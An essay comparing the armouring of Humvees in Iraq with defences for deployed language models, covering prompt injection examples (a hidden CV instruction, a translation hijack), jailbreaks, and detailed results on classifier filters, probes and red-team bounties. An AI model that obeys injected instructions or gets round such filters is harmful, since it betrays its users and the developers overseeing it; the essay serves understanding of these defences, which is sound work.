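# Armouring the Humvee in Iraq as a precedent for hardening deployed AI systems

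## What is being compared: a truck, a roadside bomb and a released AI model

The Humvee (High Mobility Multipurpose Wheeled Vehicle, or HMMWV) is the US military's general-purpose light truck. Most of the Army's Humvees had no armour in 2003. When insurgents in Iraq began attacking them with homemade bombs, the Army bolted steel plates and thick glass onto the trucks it already had there. From 2007 it moved many patrols into mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), designed from the start to survive a blast from below.

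Companies that release AI models face a similar choice. Attackers find weaknesses in a model after people have begun to use it. The company can then add protection around the model, redesign the system, or go after the attackers and restrict what the model may do. In Iraq, the US military added armour to its trucks first and replaced them later. Whether that order suits AI depends on how alike the two cases are.

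### The truck and its job

The Army wanted the Humvee to succeed the jeep, the small open vehicle it had used since the Second World War. *Then and Now* (Coultas, 2017) quotes a 1981 description from an Army magazine of a diesel truck that would carry 2,500 pounds, travel 300 miles and reach 60 miles an hour, with civilian parts wherever possible. Coultas calls it "essentially, a better Jeep". The first Humvees entered service in 1985, and soldiers used them as troop carriers, ambulances, command vehicles and weapon platforms.

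According to *Armor All*, a 2005 article in Government Executive, the Army meant the Humvee for use behind the front lines. Most of its 111,000 Humvees therefore had no permanent doors or roofs, only canvas covers with plastic windows. Armour adds little protection to a truck that stays away from the enemy, and its weight reduces how much the truck can carry. The armour kit the Army designed in 2003 weighed about a ton and a half, according to the article, more than the entire load in the 1981 description.

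The phrase "behind the front lines" slightly oversimplifies the Humvee's intended role, because the truck was expected to operate in "forward areas" under the 1981 text. That text called for run-flat tyres and protection against small splinters, specifically fragments of 16 grains (about one gram). Coultas notes that nobody drafting it had improvised explosive devices in mind.

In the summer of 2003 the American mission in Iraq changed from fighting an army to occupying a country, though war planners had not expected to stay. An occupying force has to drive among the population, where there is no clear rear area, so the same Humvee now had a different job. Sorenson and Votel (2005), both Army generals, told Congress in their testimony, *Joint Survivability Programs*, that there were 235 armoured Humvees in the theatre in May 2003. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal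 programmes for Congress, found that commanders then asked for 1,407 in August 2003 and 8,105 by September 2004.

The Pentagon had less excuse for surprise than this suggests. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) lists the share of American vehicle losses caused by mines in earlier wars: 23 per cent in the Second World War, 56 in Korea, 70 in Vietnam and 60 in Somalia. In 1994, nine years before the insurgency began, an after-action report on Somalia called the Humvee a death trap if it struck an anti-tank mine, even with the protective kit of the time.

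### Three directions of attack

An improvised explosive device, or IED, is a homemade bomb. Insurgents in Iraq usually placed IEDs beside or under roads. The US House Armed Services Committee's *Armor & Countermeasure Timeline Key Points* records more than 100 IED attacks a month by October 2003. *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) attributes to IEDs roughly half of American combat deaths by December 2003, and 50 to 80 per cent of American fatalities from summer 2005 to spring 2008.

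The direction of the attack matters most to a vehicle designer. A bomb at the roadside drives blast and metal fragments into the doors and windows, and canvas stops neither. A bomb under the road strikes the floor. The Inspector General attributes the Humvee's weakness against these bombs to its flat bottom, low weight, low ground clearance and aluminium body. A blast from below can also injure people without breaking through the floor, by throwing them against the vehicle or driving the seat up into them.

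Armour-piercing bombs, which the military calls explosively formed penetrators (EFPs), mostly hit the side of a vehicle. They go through plate that would stop ordinary fragments and spray the interior with pieces of the weapon and the vehicle's own armour. Lamb and colleagues estimate that EFPs never made up more than 5 to 10 per cent of IEDs but caused 40 per cent of IED casualties. Insurgents were using every major type of IED by 2004 or 2005, and turned more to buried bombs as armoured Humvees became common.

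The American vehicles differed in how much of this they could withstand:

- An armour kit is a set of parts for a Humvee already in service. GAO describes armoured doors, plates below the doors and behind the seats, ballistic windows and a stronger air conditioner.
- The up-armoured Humvee, or M1114, left the factory with its armour on. It had some steel on the underside, but the underside was still flat, and the Inspector General concluded that it did not adequately protect Marines from bombs below.
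- The MRAP is a family of tall, heavy trucks with a V-shaped hull, which deflects a blast from below to the sides. Feickert (2007), in *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, a briefing for Congress, gives weights from about 7 tons to 22.5 tons.

Four dates give the outline of what the military did.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | The Army builds its first 40 Humvee armour kits | House Armed Services Committee |
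| 17 February 2005 | Marine commanders in Iraq request 1,169 MRAP-type vehicles | Department of Defense Inspector General |
| April 2005 | Army depots finish making nearly 13,000 Humvee kits | Government Executive |
| 2 May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority | Department of Defense Inspector General |

"Patch first, replace later" describes when the vehicles arrived, but the Marines had asked for the replacement two months before the depots finished the patch. More than two years went by before the Pentagon gave the replacement priority.

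### How a company releases a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A company trains the model on a very large body of text and then deploys it, usually by running it on the company's own servers and letting people reach it through a website, an app or another firm's product. The company can change a model it hosts for all users at once. Some developers publish the model for anyone to download, and they cannot recall or alter the copies other people hold.

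A firm that builds an app on a model normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. A travel company might tell the model to be polite and to discuss only bookings. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the app adds whatever the user types to the system prompt and sends both to the model as a single command. Both parts are ordinary language, so their format doesn't distinguish instructions from material to work on. If the app also fetches a web page or a document, that text is added to the same input.

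Older software had a related problem. Websites keep their records in databases, which take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers solved this by passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database could never treat it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models cannot separate instructions from data in this way, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data, but the underlying technology has no such distinction built in.

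In a talk in mid-2026, the security researcher Ariel Fogel said that there was still no reliable mechanism for separating the authority of the system prompt, the user's request and the content that a model retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to get help its developer wants it to refuse. For example, a school might offer an AI homework tutor that may explain a topic but may not write the essay. A pupil who rewords the request until the tutor writes the essay has jailbroken it. The attacker here is the user, who is getting around rules set by the developer or the school.

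With prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it as an attack in which someone other than the user or the AI misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a job applicant's CV. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so instead of assessing it.

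The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) reproduced an experiment by Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to answer with a joke phrase, and GPT-3 followed it.

A wrong translation does little damage, but agents, which are AI models that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner, can do more. OpenAI says its tools can now browse the web, plan trips and help buy products, sometimes with access to a user's data in other apps. David C's rule for estimating the danger is to imagine giving the attacker those tools directly and ask what the worst outcome would be.

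Agents also enlarge the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to influence a system. A chatbot that sees only what its user types has one such point, while an agent that sorts someone's email has one for every person who can write to that user. OpenAI describes the same shift in its own products, from conversations between one user and one AI to conversations that draw on many sources, including the internet.

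A released AI model most resembles the Humvee in that its owner took something that worked tolerably in sheltered conditions and sent it where strangers could get at it. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because AI companies replace their models far more often than the Army replaces its trucks. But a newer model that still takes in instructions and data as one stream has kept the relevant weakness, much as the armoured M1114 kept the Humvee's flat floor.

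### The correspondence and the three positions

The comparison pairs the two histories as follows.

| Iraq | AI |
|---|---|
| Humvee | Deployed model |
| Patrols and convoys among insurgents | Agents that read material from strangers |
| IED | Jailbreak or prompt injection |
| Insurgents who change their attacks | Adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes method to beat it |
| Armour kit | Add-on defence: a filter around an existing model, or extra training against known attacks |
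| MRAP | Redesign: a change to how the system works that removes the weakness or puts it out of attackers' reach |

The last pair is the weakest match. According to the Inspector General, manufacturers already had mature mine-resistant designs before 2003, so the Pentagon could buy a vehicle whose hull protected against the blast itself. David C, however, thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. On that view, a redesign mostly limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds, and the model remains as vulnerable to injection as before.

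Three positions on what to do recur on both sides:

- Position one is to protect what is in the field, because the trucks or models are in use today and a replacement would take time.
- Position two is to replace the design, because protection added afterwards leaves the underlying weakness in place.
- Position three is to rely mainly on pursuing the attackers and limiting use, because attackers will find a way past any protection.

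These positions come from separate debates. Officers, members of Congress and defence analysts argued about vehicles, while security researchers and AI companies are arguing about models, so someone who favoured the MRAP has not necessarily taken a view on language models. The Army's kit designers acted on position one, and the Marine commanders who wrote the request of February 2005 held position two. Lamb and colleagues write that the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation preferred position three. Its staff wanted to work "left of the boom", stopping bombs before they went off.

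The positions overlap more in the AI debate. OpenAI, writing about the defence of its browser agent, argues for position one, finding new attacks internally before outsiders use them and shipping fixes faster. In the same passage, it also calls for investment in other security controls. David C recommends position two, with ordinary software limiting what the model may do, but also advises, in line with position three, that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

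## Position one, the vehicle: armour the Humvees already in Iraq

The Army argued for armouring the Humvees it already had because new armoured ones would take too long to build. In August 2003 its only supplier of up-armoured Humvees, O'Gara-Hess & Eisenhardt, was building 51 a month, according to GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005). Commanders wanted 1,407, which would have taken more than two years at that rate. Meanwhile, soldiers had to keep driving trucks with canvas doors.

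Major General Stephen Speakes, who worked on force development for the Army staff, told reporters in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Special Defense Department Briefing* (2004) that the Army could not "automatically or magically swap out" all its equipment in Iraq, but could put armour kits on it. At the same briefing Brigadier General Jeffrey Sorenson, an acquisition official, argued that an armoured vehicle arriving even a day or a week sooner could save a life. On this reasoning, the kit can be worse than the vehicle it stands in for, as long as it is clearly better than canvas and arrives much earlier.

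In 2003, the better vehicle the Army had in mind was the M1114, a Humvee armoured in the factory, rather than the MRAP. The choice was between that and adding armour to Humvees in the field.

### From scrap metal to the first 40 kits

Soldiers in Iraq began armouring their Humvees before the Army did. They bolted on scrap metal, stacked sandbags against the doors and hung flak vests over the plastic windows, and people called the result "hillbilly armor", Government Executive reported. The Army began by ordering units around the world to send their M1114s to Iraq. By September 2004, according to GAO, it had moved 2,797 vehicles this way, more than the 2,533 new ones the factory had built for the region.

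The manufacturer said it would need months to reach its peak rate. The Army therefore gathered eight people at Aberdeen Proving Ground, its test site in Maryland, and gave them 30 days to find a cheap way to protect thousands of Humvees. They included a physicist, a welder, a machinist and a major with an engineering background. The team met each morning to propose ideas, machinists and welders built crude models overnight, and the team tested those the next afternoon. Government Executive describes what it ruled out:

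- Lightweight composite armour would have taken far too long to manufacture.
- Plexiglass windows and aluminium doors were too easy to destroy.
- A steel cage like the one on the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, made the Humvee nearly two feet wider and harder to turn.

Of the options that failed, only plexiglass and aluminium did so because they protected too little. The team settled on steel plates, reinforced doors and bulletproof windows, which soldiers could bolt on with tools they already had in Iraq. Michael Keele, an engineer on the team, said the design used no breakthrough technology. The team wanted something the Army could make by the hundred and ship quickly.

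In September 2003 Major Dan Rusin drove four prototype doors to the headquarters of Army Materiel Command and showed them to its commander, General Paul Kern, in a parking lot. Kern had a colonel take one door to Iraq, where commanders asked how soon they could have full kits. Engineers settled the final design over a holiday weekend in October, including where soldiers should drill the holes.

The Army normally waits for detailed requirements before it builds hardware. Rusin wanted "irreversible momentum", so he pushed two Army laboratories to build 40 kits first, out of surplus materials. He had them by Halloween and flew to Iraq to check that soldiers fitted them correctly. Congress and the Army approved an order for 1,000 kits in December. The Army had begun buying special steel and glass while it was still testing them, according to an article from the U.S. Marine Corps.

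Accounts of the finished kit's weight and fitting time differ. Speakes said a typical kit weighed just over 1,000 pounds, while Government Executive put it at a ton and a half. By the magazine's own totals, the Army turned 13 million pounds of steel into nearly 13,000 kits, or about 1,000 pounds each, not counting the glass, which is closer to Speakes's figure. Government Executive also says fitting took four to six hours, while Speakes gave 30 to 40 hours of labour. Both figures can be right if about seven people worked on each truck.

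### Three levels of armour

By December 2004 the Army was sorting its armoured vehicles into three levels. Sorenson and Votel called the first level the optimal solution and the third an interim one.

| Level | What it was | What it protected against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A vehicle with factory armour, such as the M1114 | Bullets, bomb fragments and many types of mine | Flat underside |
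| II | A tested kit for a vehicle already in service | Many of the same bullets, fragments and mines | No floor or roof plates in the basic Humvee kit |
| III | Steel that units or workshops in the region cut and fitted | Bullets and fragments that struck the steel | No ballistic glass |

Sorenson told reporters that the three armour levels referred to where the armour came from, and that all three used the same steel. A reporter objected that the doors on level III Humvees were open at the top, and Sorenson agreed that they were. The opening was a serious weakness against roadside bombs.

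Sorenson said that some of the plates soldiers had improvised early on were causing more casualties, and the Army responded by supplying approved steel and patterns for cutting it. Speakes, who had overseen such work in Kuwait, said that the first designs were primitive but the standard had since become very high.

Colonel John Rooney, who led the testing at Aberdeen, explained how the Army screened armour from outside firms. More than 40 vendors had sent 207 proposals. His staff fired the weapons then causing casualties in Iraq at a sample of each material, and had results within 24 to 48 hours. If the sample held, the vendor supplied a full kit, which the testers mounted on a vehicle and attacked with a mine, a rocket-propelled grenade and an IED. They measured the forces on the people inside and checked that the kit did not break into fragments. By the time Rooney gave this account, the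 Army had tested 12 kits for the Humvee and was mainly using three.

The Marines followed the same policy but replaced their armour as they went, as Nyland and Catto (2005) told Congress in *Marine Corps Vehicle Armoring and Improvised Explosive Device Countermeasures*. Within ten weeks of the order, they had fitted steel three-sixteenths of an inch thick to all 3,049 vehicles of the force going to Iraq in March 2004. They then moved to harder plates twice as thick, and in November 2004 they began producing a third version, the Marine Armor Kit. Its side armour tested slightly better than the M1114's, but its underbody protection was somewhat worse. Nyland and Catto defended the kit as "a necessary interim solution" that could reach more vehicles quickly. By June 2005 the Marines were rushing extra underbody plates for 400 Humvees to Iraq by air. Over the same period, however, the bombs had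 grown from small mortar rounds to large artillery shells and stacked mines.

### Why supply lagged behind demand

GAO's figures show how far the Army had to go.

| | First requirement | Requirement by September 2004 | Supplied by September 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour kits | 8,400 (November 2003) | 13,872 | 8,771 |
| Up-armoured Humvees (M1114) | 1,407 (August 2003) | 8,105 | 5,330 |

By September 2004 the Army had supplied more kits than commanders first requested, and almost four times as many M1114s, but it was still thousands short of the current requirement for each. General Peter Schoomaker, the Army's chief of staff, described the M1114 requirement rising through 3,000, 4,150 and 6,223, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Pentagon acknowledges shortage of armored Humvees* (2004). He said the Army had by then concluded that it had better armour everything it had in Iraq.

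The House Armed Services Committee dates the requirement for 8,400 kits to September 2003, while GAO dates it to November 2003. The committee gives the later figure as 13,876.

The Army ordered kits in small lots. Government Executive lists 1,000 in early December 2003, another 3,670 that month and 2,090 in March 2004, followed by five more orders up to January 2005, one of them for only 450. Fred Smith, deputy director of the organisation that ran the Army's own factories, said he could have built every kit in six months if the Army had given him the full number at the outset. The work took nine months longer. The Army had chosen those factories over a contractor partly because it expected to keep changing its mind. "You can change your mind a hundred times," Smith said, but the Army's frequent changes slowed the factories down.

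The supply of steel also limited the pace of armouring. When the Army placed its March 2004 order, its main supplier, Mittal Steel in Pennsylvania, said the plate would take at least six months. Duncan Hunter, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, sent a staff member to the mill, and the owners agreed to put off commercial work. According to the committee's timeline, the agreement came in February and cut four months from the delivery schedule. Tom Dean, who managed armour plate at the mill, said the company could have made much more, much sooner, if the Army had told it the total needed. He added that the Army often took six to eight weeks to find the money for a new order.

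Late funding also held back the M1114. In October 2003 the Army needed 3,279 of them, but its programme managers had funds for 1,456. The requirement rose in June 2004 and again in August, and a further $572 million arrived only on 25 August. GAO reports that the managers wanted assured funding at least three months before delivery so that the factory could run at a steady high rate, but they did not know when money would come or how much.

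None of this fully explains why kit production slowed. By GAO's figures, Army factories made 35 kits in December 2003 and 3,998 in April 2004, but only 333 a month by September. Government Executive gives a similar peak of 1,000 a week. Managers told GAO that the seven depots and arsenals could have kept up the top rate without disrupting other work. In February 2004, a contractor-run plant offered 800 four-door kits a month, but the managers turned it down because of contract timing and price. GAO could not establish what criteria officials had used to set the pace. The requirement eventually grew by 5,472 kits, which the factories could have built in about six weeks at April's rate, given enough steel.

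### The question in Kuwait

On 8 December 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld met about 2,300 soldiers at a camp in Kuwait, most of them on their way to Iraq. Specialist Thomas Wilson asked why they had to "dig through local landfills" for scrap metal and damaged ballistic glass to armour their vehicles. ABC News' *Rumsfeld Responds to U.S. Soldier's Grilling* (2004) reports that the soldiers shouted their approval. A newspaper reporter, Edward Lee Pitts, had prompted the question.

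People remember Rumsfeld's reply for one line, "you go to war with the Army you have". Brookings' *You go to war with the press you have* criticises news outlets for endlessly repeating the line without the rest of the answer. In the full text, published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary Rumsfeld Town Hall Meeting in Kuwait* (2004), Rumsfeld said that the Army was armouring about 400 vehicles a month and could not go faster. He called this "a matter of physics", meaning production capacity, not money or desire. He added that a bomb could destroy an up-armoured Humvee, or even a tank.

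The full answer is more reasonable than the famous line, but Armor Holdings, which owned the M1114 armour factory, soon contradicted the claim about capacity. It announced that it could build 100 more M1114s a month if the Army asked. The Pentagon blamed miscommunication, according to The Washington Times (2004). A week after the exchange in Kuwait, Sorenson told reporters that the company had given 450 a month as its limit at a meeting he attended in February. He also said the Army had needed less than 24 hours to change the contract and raise the target to 550.

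GAO's later account supports neither side entirely. The Army's agreement with the company allowed for 500 vehicles in October 2004, but the plan was for 460. Army officials told GAO that when requirements rose that summer, they lacked the funding to ask for the maximum of 550. Capacity did limit production in 2003, when the factory was making a few dozen vehicles a month, but by the time Rumsfeld spoke, money had also been a limit.

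### The criticism and the Army's reply

Hunter said that the Army supply system "suffers a case of the slows". According to his committee's timeline, for example, commanders asked for 4,760 more kits in March 2004, and the Army did not validate the request until August. GAO complained that the Defense Department had left capacity idle without telling Congress how much it had.

Gary Motsek, director of support operations at Army Materiel Command, answered the critics in Government Executive, saying, "Name one other acquisition program that has gotten out this fast." Lieutenant Colonel Jeff Voigt, who coordinated the add-on armour, said that shifting funds normally took three to six months and that the Army had cut this to 30 to 60 days. The Army sometimes paid for materials before it had permission to move the money. Sorenson told reporters that "this is not Wal-Mart", since steel alone could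 take 12 to 16 weeks to arrive. Even by the committee's own timeline, the Army finished 6,670 kits in May 2004, six months ahead of its original schedule, though the committee had pressed for the faster schedule.

Motsek compared the kits with other military purchases, and GAO compared them with what the factories could have made. Both comparisons are fair. The Army had a design and 40 working kits within a few months of the first serious bombings, which is very fast by its own standards. It lost most of the time afterwards, deciding how many kits to buy and finding the money.

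Critics also said the Army should have foreseen the need for armour. Speakes rejected this, saying that understanding that battlefield had been the hardest challenge any leader there faced. The generals also said that they had wanted less obtrusive vehicles so that troops could engage with Iraqis, and that they had then met a threat they did not anticipate (USINFO, 2004).

GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2006), a second audit, makes that defence harder to accept. In January 1996, after operations in Somalia, Haiti and Rwanda, the Army approved a formal requirement for armour kits that crews could add to trucks when an operation called for them. The requirement listed IEDs among the threats. Engineers built prototypes for the Humvee and a five-ton truck and blast-tested the design. The Army then spent the money on other priorities. When it wrote another requirement in November 2003, it cited the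 1996 document as the basis.

Engineers reused what they had learned from the earlier work, and the Army took a small number of truck kits made for Bosnia out of storage, but it had no large stock to draw on. The Army took 18 months, until May 2005, to install the 3,780 kits for medium and heavy trucks that it had first asked for in November 2003. GAO found that the Army had again placed contracts for less than the full requirement, and that shortages of parts such as door handles had held up production. Neither Army nor Pentagon officials could document why the money had come late. The Pentagon replied that its existing process already did what GAO recommended.

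In February 2005 Army Secretary Francis Harvey told Congress that the number of armoured vehicles in the region had grown more than a hundredfold since August 2003, according to *Army Chief: All Iraq Vehicles Armored* (2005). That month commanders stopped letting unarmoured vehicles leave protected bases.

Some in the Army doubted that the armoured Humvee was the right goal. In a 2004 memo, General Larry Ellis, head of Army Forces Command, asked for more Strykers in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Defense Tech post *Newsweek: 1/4 of G.I. Deaths from Armor Lack* (2004) quotes Ellis as writing that field commanders found the up-armoured Humvee "is not providing the solution the Army hoped to achieve".

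### What the weight did to the truck

GAO lists the Humvee's payload as 4,400 pounds, the figure for its heavy variants. A 1,000-pound armour kit uses almost a quarter of that.

The first heavy kit snapped a Humvee's front drive shaft in braking tests at 10 miles an hour, Rooney said, so the Army used it only on models with a stronger chassis. Mechanics had to replace ball joints, which connect the wheels to the suspension, about three times as often as before. A ball joint that comes apart on the road causes an accident, so the Army told crews to do extra checks every day. Fuel use also rose, and the Pentagon acknowledged in its reply to GAO's 2005 audit that add-on armour had increased demand for spare parts.

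Speed also limited what the Army could learn about the kits before sending them out. Testers drove a vehicle 3,000 miles in about two weeks, but decided whether a kit was acceptable after the first 1,000 miles. By the time they had run the Humvee kits for 12,000 miles, long enough to show lasting wear, soldiers had been using them for months.

Extra weight also made the Humvee harder to control and more likely to roll over, according to *High-Mobility Multipurpose Wheeled Vehicle Rollover Accidents and Injuries to U.S. Army Soldiers* (Lo, Giffin, Pakulski and colleagues, 2017). The study found 819 rollovers, in which 151 people died, in the Army's official accident records from October 1991 to May 2013. The M1114 accounted for 35 per cent of the more severe accidents. Military Times' *It's time to fix the Army's aging Humvee fleet* (2019), citing an Army-commissioned study, reports that rollover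 deaths rose from one in 2001 to a peak of 35 in 2005.

Those totals overstate the effect of armour, because the Army was driving far more in 2005 than in 2001, and in a war. Without the number of miles driven, nobody can calculate a rate per mile. A Dayton Daily News analysis of Army records, summarised in CBS News' *Report Sounds Alarm On Humvee Design*, provides a better comparison. It found that accidents involving the M1114 were much more likely to be rollovers than accidents involving other Humvees. That pattern doesn't depend on how many M1114s were on the road, although differences in speed, roads and drivers could explain some of it. Between March 2003 and November 2005, 60 of the 85 soldiers who died in Humvee accidents in Iraq died in rollovers. Gunners, who rode partly outside the roof, were the most exposed.

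Scott Badenoch, a vehicle engineer who was working with the military on a lighter replacement for the Humvee, told the newspaper that he believed the armour had caused more deaths than it had prevented. The accident records cannot support that, because they contain no estimate of how many people survived a bomb thanks to the armour. Seat belts were a simple remedy for much of the harm. Lo and colleagues calculated that people without belts were 5.6 times as likely to die in a rollover as those wearing them, and that belts could have prevented 56 per cent of the deaths. The Army improved the belts and gave drivers more training on the armoured Humvee.

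By 2006 soldiers were facing bombs the M1114 was not designed to withstand, and that April the Army began fitting Frag Kit 5, a set of heavier doors that added another layer of steel over the factory armour. Each of the four doors weighed about 600 pounds. Armoured doors could jam shut in an attack and trap the people inside. *Humvee armor adds hazard* (Vanden Brook, 2007) reported that the Army was altering the doors of every armoured Humvee in combat in Iraq for this reason. One fix was a large hook on the outside, so that another truck could pull the door off with a cable.

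The Army designed the next version, Frag Kit 6, to protect against EFPs, and was still developing it in 2008. It added roughly another 1,000 pounds, and soldiers might have needed a mechanical aid to open the doors. It also made the truck two feet wider than it was with Frag Kit 5, about the same added width as the steel cage the Aberdeen team had turned down in 2003.

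## Position one, the AI system: add defences to models already released

AI companies that add defences to a released model start with what is already in use for the same reason the Army did. They also doubt that testing before release can find every weakness. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They feared the same outcome as in image recognition, where a decade of research and thousands of papers had made little progress against deliberate attacks. They argued that if no fixed defence lasts, a company should watch for new attacks and respond to each quickly.

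A filter suits that approach because a company can update it when a new kind of misuse appears, without retraining the main model. The filter is usually a classifier, a second and often smaller model that labels text as allowed or not.

Developers do not expect any filter to catch everything, so they stack several defences, each meant to stop some of what the others miss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by trying a sample of attacks against a model with increasing levels of protection. About 16 per cent succeeded against a version with no safety training, and 14 per cent against the normal version. Adding a filter on the user's input cut that to 2 per cent, and adding another on the model's output cut it to 0.5 per cent.

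Even an imperfect defence can frustrate an attacker who has a long task. Suppose someone needs ten correct answers in a row and has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one. If success on one question tells you nothing about the next, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues made a similar calculation, which they called illustrative, taking the 60 per cent from their most successful tester. They call a method that works on nearly every question a universal jailbreak. An attacker who finds one is much more likely to get all ten answers, so Anthropic concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks.

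### Filters on questions and answers

Sharma and colleagues built their filters to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team turned the rules into training data in four steps:

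1. A model without safety training wrote questions on all the topics, allowed and forbidden, and then answered them.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team translated and reworded the examples and applied known jailbreak methods to them, so that the filter would meet the same content in many forms.
4. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new ones, and the team added a pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

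They then trained two filters. One checks what the user types. The other checks the answer as the model produces it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is far too much for a working product.

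Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. Jailbreak success fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. The narrower subject partly explains why this version refused less than the prototype. When the team applied the better method to the prototype's wider rules, the filters refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

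Anthropic later opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic has since counted only one universal jailbreak among them, so the others probably combined several methods.

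### Making the filters lighter

The early filters judged the question and the answer separately, so they could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced them with a single filter that checks the answer in the context of the question. This filter was more robust but took 50% more computing power to run.

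To reduce the computing required, the team put a simpler filter in front of the better one. The first filter passes suspicious exchanges on for a closer check instead of refusing them. A false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing, so the team could set the first filter to flag far more exchanges than a company could reasonably refuse.

In the final version, the low-compute filter is a linear probe. The main model calculates many internal numbers for each token as it writes its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score, *z*. Because the model has already calculated the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation.

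Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each label covers the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score those openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged *z* over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the error at each point in proportion to *e* to the power *z*. Points with a low harm score then hardly count, while a high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

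The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the better filter. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the filter's and decides on the total. The team compared all four designs:

| Design | Added computing (older filters = 100) | Serious flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, question and answer checked separately | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
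| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better filter | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, compared with about a quarter for the older filters. That saving is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on very few flaws. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious flaw, compared with about four expected at the older filters' rate. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the version with two ordinary filters, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

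Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the previous year's 0.38 per cent. But their rebuilt copy of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so the new design accounts for little of the fall.

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32 and 49 per cent under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, and a novice may not recognise that it is wrong.

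### From one reported attack to a new filter

Peng and colleagues tested how much a filter could learn from a single example. They chose six kinds of jailbreak and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model summarised the method in each example and wrote 1,000 variations on it for other harmful requests. The team trained a filter on the variations and on harmless questions, and set its threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level.

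Attack success fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold on altered versions that were new to the filter. Writing more variations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains. But the method works only if someone notices the attack, and Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it.

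Anthropic adopted the method. In 2025 it took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, sorted them by date, trained a filter on variations of the first half and tested it on the second. Attack success fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. This test was closer to real use than the one with six chosen methods, because the later prompts came from people trying whatever they could think of. But those people had never faced the retrained filter, so the test did not measure how they would adapt to it.

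The homework tutor from the earlier jailbreak example can show the whole process. Suppose a pupil gets an essay out of it and a teacher reports the conversation. Anthropic gives times for most of the steps with its own filters:

| Step | What the company does for the tutor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Repeats the pupil's method and checks whether it works for other essays | Not given |
| Retrain | Generates variations on the conversation for other subjects and trains a new filter on them | 30–40 minutes |
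| Test | Tries the new filter on other attacks and on ordinary homework questions | 1–2 hours |
| Deploy | Puts the new filter in front of the tutor for every school | Sometimes days |

The technical work takes an afternoon, but Anthropic typically allows 1 to 10 days for such a fix. If an attack exposes a fundamental weakness that needs a new kind of defence, the company expects to take weeks or months. The Army's kits were also designed quickly but took a long time to reach everyone who needed them.

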